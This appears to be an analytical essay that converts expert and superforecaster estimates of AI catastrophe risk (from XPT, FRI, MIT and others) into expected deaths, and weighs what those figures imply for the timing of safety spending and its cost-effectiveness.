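Suppose nine forecasters put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 5%. The median is 0.01%, which gives 80,000 expected deaths. The mean is (9 × 0.01% + 5%) / 10, or 0.509%, which gives 4.1 million, nearly all of it due to the tenth forecaster. The mean is the right figure for a reader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenth forecaster is right.

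The XPT's answers are skewed in this way. Among all participants who gave a figure above zero for AI extinction by 2100, the median yearly risk was 0.013% and the mean was 0.12%. With a population of 8 billion, these come to about 1 million and 9.6 million expected deaths a year. The geometric mean is about 0.0055%, or 440,000 deaths a year, so the choice of average changes the result by a factor of more than twenty. One participant in twenty put the yearly risk above 0.59%, and one in twenty put it below one in 80 million.

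A few answers can determine the mean. In the opening stage, one superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a 21.9% chance. That answer alone would add about 20 million expected deaths to the group's mean for extinction, 250 times the 80,000 implied by the median forecast for catastrophe. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, FRI confirmed that the superforecasters' answers to that question had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. One answer of 21.9% among 87 zeros would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

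The mean is the right way to combine the answers only if they deserve equal trust, and some XPT participants gave impossible answers. Dropping the few highest and lowest answers before averaging would protect against careless ones, but it would also remove anyone who had a sound reason for an extreme view. The median is safest to use as a typical participant's estimate, with a warning that the group's expected harm is probably several times larger.

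The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts point the other way. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.001% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which implies 8,000 expected deaths. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.03%, which implies 240,000.

### Disasters that kill fewer than 800 million people

An AI disaster that killed 50 million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would fall below the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe. One way to gauge how much the threshold might leave out is to calculate how likely a smaller disaster would have to be by 2030 to add as many expected deaths as the catastrophe forecasts do. That probability is the forecasts' expected deaths divided by the number of people the disaster would kill.

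| Deaths in the smaller disaster | Chance that matches the superforecasters' 80,000 | Chance that matches the AI experts' 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% | none |
| 10 million | 0.8% | 28% |
| 100 million | 0.08% | 2.8% |

Even if it were certain, an event that kills a million people would add only a million expected deaths, fewer than the 2.8 million from catastrophe implied by the AI experts' forecast. An 8% chance of such an event would be enough to match the superforecasters' figure. Whether small disasters cause more expected deaths than catastrophe before 2030 therefore depends partly on whose forecast of catastrophe one accepts.

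The nearest forecast of a million-death event is Samotsvety's 10% chance over the ten years from 2024. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of such an event by the end of 2030 is roughly 6%. At a million deaths, this gives 60,000 expected deaths, less than the 80,000 implied by the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast. But a million is the minimum, and if such events killed 5 million people on average, the figure would be 300,000.

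The lowest individual estimate, 1% over the decade, gives about 6,000 expected deaths by 2030 at the minimum toll, and the highest, 40%, gives about 270,000. Some of those deaths would also happen without AI. The forecasters counted wars fought with AI, and while at least one of them thought war was likely, largely because of superintelligence, others gave a substantial chance of a war over Taiwan regardless of AI. Nobody in the exercise estimated how many more people would die with AI than without it.

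The 2026 panel's question about smaller events is less informative about deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both put a one-in-four chance on such an event happening by 2031 if it happened by 2050. Multiplying by their 62% and 70% chances of an event by 2050 gives about 16% and 18%. An event needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to qualify, and 50 deaths per event would mean eight or nine expected deaths. For expected deaths to reach 80,000, these events would have to kill about half a million people on average. Most would probably kill fewer, since forecasters most often had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind, which could cause $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. But one event in a hundred that killed 50 million people would be enough to produce that average.

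The five-year estimates from MIT can't supply the missing number either, because they don't separate deaths from other kinds of harm. The highest, 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, would give 215,000 expected deaths if every catastrophic outcome killed a million people. But MIT FutureTech told participants to rate each outcome by its most severe type of harm, so someone who expected a hugely expensive cyberattack and no deaths would have put points in the same category as someone who expected a plague. The estimate would match the superforecasters' 80,000 if about 37% of those points stood for a million deaths and the rest for none, but the real share can't be determined from the answers.

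In a study of how language models affect biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology, most of them with doctorates, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if language models had achieved certain results in tests of their abilities. Leading generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The extra 1.2 percentage points can reasonably be attributed to AI. If the epidemic killed a million people, that increase would add 12,000 expected deaths in 2028, more than the 9,800 a year implied by the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe. The estimate applies only if AI reaches those test results, and it would be proportionally lower for a smaller epidemic.

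Adding these smaller disasters to the catastrophe forecasts would count some deaths twice, because nearly every event that kills 800 million people also kills a million in some year. For the superforecasters the overlap is tiny, and by their figures an account of early AI risk that covers only catastrophe probably misses much of the expected loss of life. The AI experts' 2.8 million expected deaths from catastrophe are harder for smaller disasters to exceed. But the XPT had no question for them about smaller disasters, and people who give catastrophe a 0.35% chance would probably have given smaller disasters a high probability.

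### Before 2030 and before transformative AI

The risk by 2030 differs from the risk before transformative AI, though the two are easy to confuse because most participants expected such AI much later than 2030. The risk by 2030 includes futures in which transformative AI arrives in 2027 and causes a catastrophe in 2029. The risk before transformative AI excludes those futures but includes the years after 2030 in any future where such AI hasn't yet arrived.

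The chance of an AI catastrophe before both 2031 and transformative AI can't exceed the total chance of an AI catastrophe before 2031. It is therefore at most 0.01% by the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.35% by the AI experts'. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, the expected deaths would be at most 800,000 and 28 million, respectively. The lower limit is zero in both cases, since all of the risk could come from futures with transformative AI.

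The AI experts' figure probably overstates the risk before transformative AI by more than the superforecasters' does, because the experts gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2030. If AGI that arrived by then carried a 2% risk of catastrophe before 2031, it would account for 0.18 percentage points of their 0.35%. The remaining 0.17% implies at least 1.4 million expected deaths. If the risk were 4%, AGI would account for the whole 0.35%.

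By the same logic, the 0.73% for 2050 is an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe before both 2051 and transformative AI, but this limit is too loose to be useful. One superforecaster might expect transformative AI in 2035, with all the danger after it. Another might expect it after 2050, with the danger coming from armies that rely on faulty AI. Both could answer 0.73%, which gives 5.8 million expected deaths, but all of those deaths would come after transformative AI in the first forecast and before it in the second.

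The estimate depends heavily on the definition of transformative AI. The superforecasters thought AGI by 2050 likely enough that a 3.6% risk of catastrophe in those futures would account for their whole 0.73% forecast. But they gave transformative AI, which FRI defined by a leap in world GDP, only a 3.75% chance by 2070. For futures with that kind of growth to account for the whole 0.73%, almost one in five of them would have to end in catastrophe by 2050. If one in twenty did, they would account for about 0.19 percentage points. The other 0.54 would come from futures without transformative AI, with 4.3 million expected deaths. Oddly, the economic definition would also count a catastrophe as coming before transformative AI if an AGI killed a billion people before it had made anyone richer.

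The totals for the whole period before AGI assume that the yearly danger without AGI continues after 2030 at its average for the years before. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that passes the XPT's four-part test was 2060, and 9,800 expected deaths a year until then gives about 370,000. The AI experts' median date was 2046, and 340,000 a year gives about 8 million. These totals are too high if AGI accounts for much of the early risk, and too low if AI without general intelligence becomes more dangerous as armies and infrastructure come to depend on it, as many XPT participants expected.

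### Whether the early figures should change spending

A low early risk can seem like a reason to focus on the 2030s and 2040s instead of the near term, and the arithmetic supports this. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* gives figures for 2050 for readers who think a catastrophe by 2030 is extremely unlikely because 2030 is so soon. Cutting the superforecasters' risk for 2031 to 2050 by 1% would save 58,000 expected lives, compared with 800 for the same cut in the risk before 2031. For the AI experts, the numbers are 370,000 and 28,000.

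The comparison assumes that both reductions in risk cost the same, and it doesn't show when the work should be done. Research that takes ten years must start in the 2020s to be useful in the 2030s. Some work, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, would lower the risk in both periods. A negligible risk before 2030 justifies spending little on measures that protect only those years, but it is a poor reason to delay work on later risks.

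In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that expected losses of this size already justify a lot of spending under the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to ordinary risks. They reject the longtermist argument for preventing disasters, which is based on the huge number of people who might live in the future. They think it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments therefore can't use it.

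The forum post borrows its method from American agencies, which use a value of a statistical life. This is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. If each of 100,000 people would pay $70 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but the post uses $7 million, the bottom of the department's range. The post also discounts future benefits by 3% a year.

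Superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of about 350 million Americans would cause 35 million deaths, so the expected number is 3,500. Cutting the risk by 1% of its size (from 0.01% to 0.0099%) would save 35 expected lives, worth $245 million. Discounting over eight years reduces this to about $0.2 billion, the figure in the post. The same relative cut is worth $8.4 billion for the risk by 2050 and $5.9 billion for the risk by 2100. The 2100 figure is smaller, although it covers many more deaths, because discounting at 3% for 78 years divides the benefit by ten. All these values are too low because the post treats every death as happening at the end of its period.

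Even the superforecasters' low early figure would justify the United States alone in spending $0.2 billion over eight years, or about $25 million a year, if the money cut the risk by 1%. With the AI experts' figure, the amount would be 35 times larger, or almost $900 million a year. Ord estimated that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. By comparison, NASA spent $150 million in 2019 on tracking asteroids and comets. The superforecasters' forecast for all natural hazards other than disease implies about 21,000 expected deaths by 2030, a quarter of their figure for AI.

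The argument is weakest in assuming that money can buy a 1% cut in the early risk. Nobody knows what that would cost, and it could be impossible before 2031 at any price. Charities also face a harder standard than a government's willingness to pay. One commenter on the post used a cost of about $5,000 for each life that the Against Malaria Foundation saves. At that rate, the cut is worth $4 million on the superforecasters' median and $140 million on the AI experts'. If it cost $20 million, it would be a better use of a donor's money than mosquito nets on the AI experts' median, but a worse one on the superforecasters'.

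The early figures can guide some decisions despite their uncertainty. Participants were probably unable to tell 0.01% from 0.1%, a difference between 80,000 and 800,000 expected deaths, and their record on resolved questions gives no reason to prefer either group's long-run view. But a donor comparing a 1% cut in the early risk with mosquito nets should fund the cut at $1 million and reject it at $1 billion, whichever group's median they use. The disagreement between the groups matters at prices in between. It would matter less with better estimates of what safety measures achieve, but the XPT did not collect any.

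XPT participants gave AI the largest share of extra money and researchers, but Hadshar stresses that those questions were about additions to existing efforts. When participants had to divide $50 billion from scratch, both superforecasters and experts gave AI a smaller percentage, and after the tournament the superforecasters gave it the second-largest share, behind nuclear risk.

Expected deaths explain some of this. By 2030, the superforecasters' forecasts imply about 4 million deaths from nuclear catastrophe, almost fifty times their figure for AI. By 2100, counting extinction as 8 billion deaths, the forecasts for their two priorities imply 37 million deaths from nuclear catastrophe and 44 million from AI. The forum post cites $5.2 billion of American spending on nuclear threat reduction in 2008, more than a hundred times the top of Ord's range for AI spending. People who think the two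 dangers are about equally deadly over the century therefore have good reason to give the next dollar to reducing AI risk.

The allocations are weaker evidence about the early years, because FRI didn't ask participants to divide the money between dates. A superforecaster who thought AI harmless until 2040 could have given it the largest share because of the risk in later decades. Hadshar adds that the value of spending on a danger depends on its size, whether anything can reduce it, and how much money it already receives.
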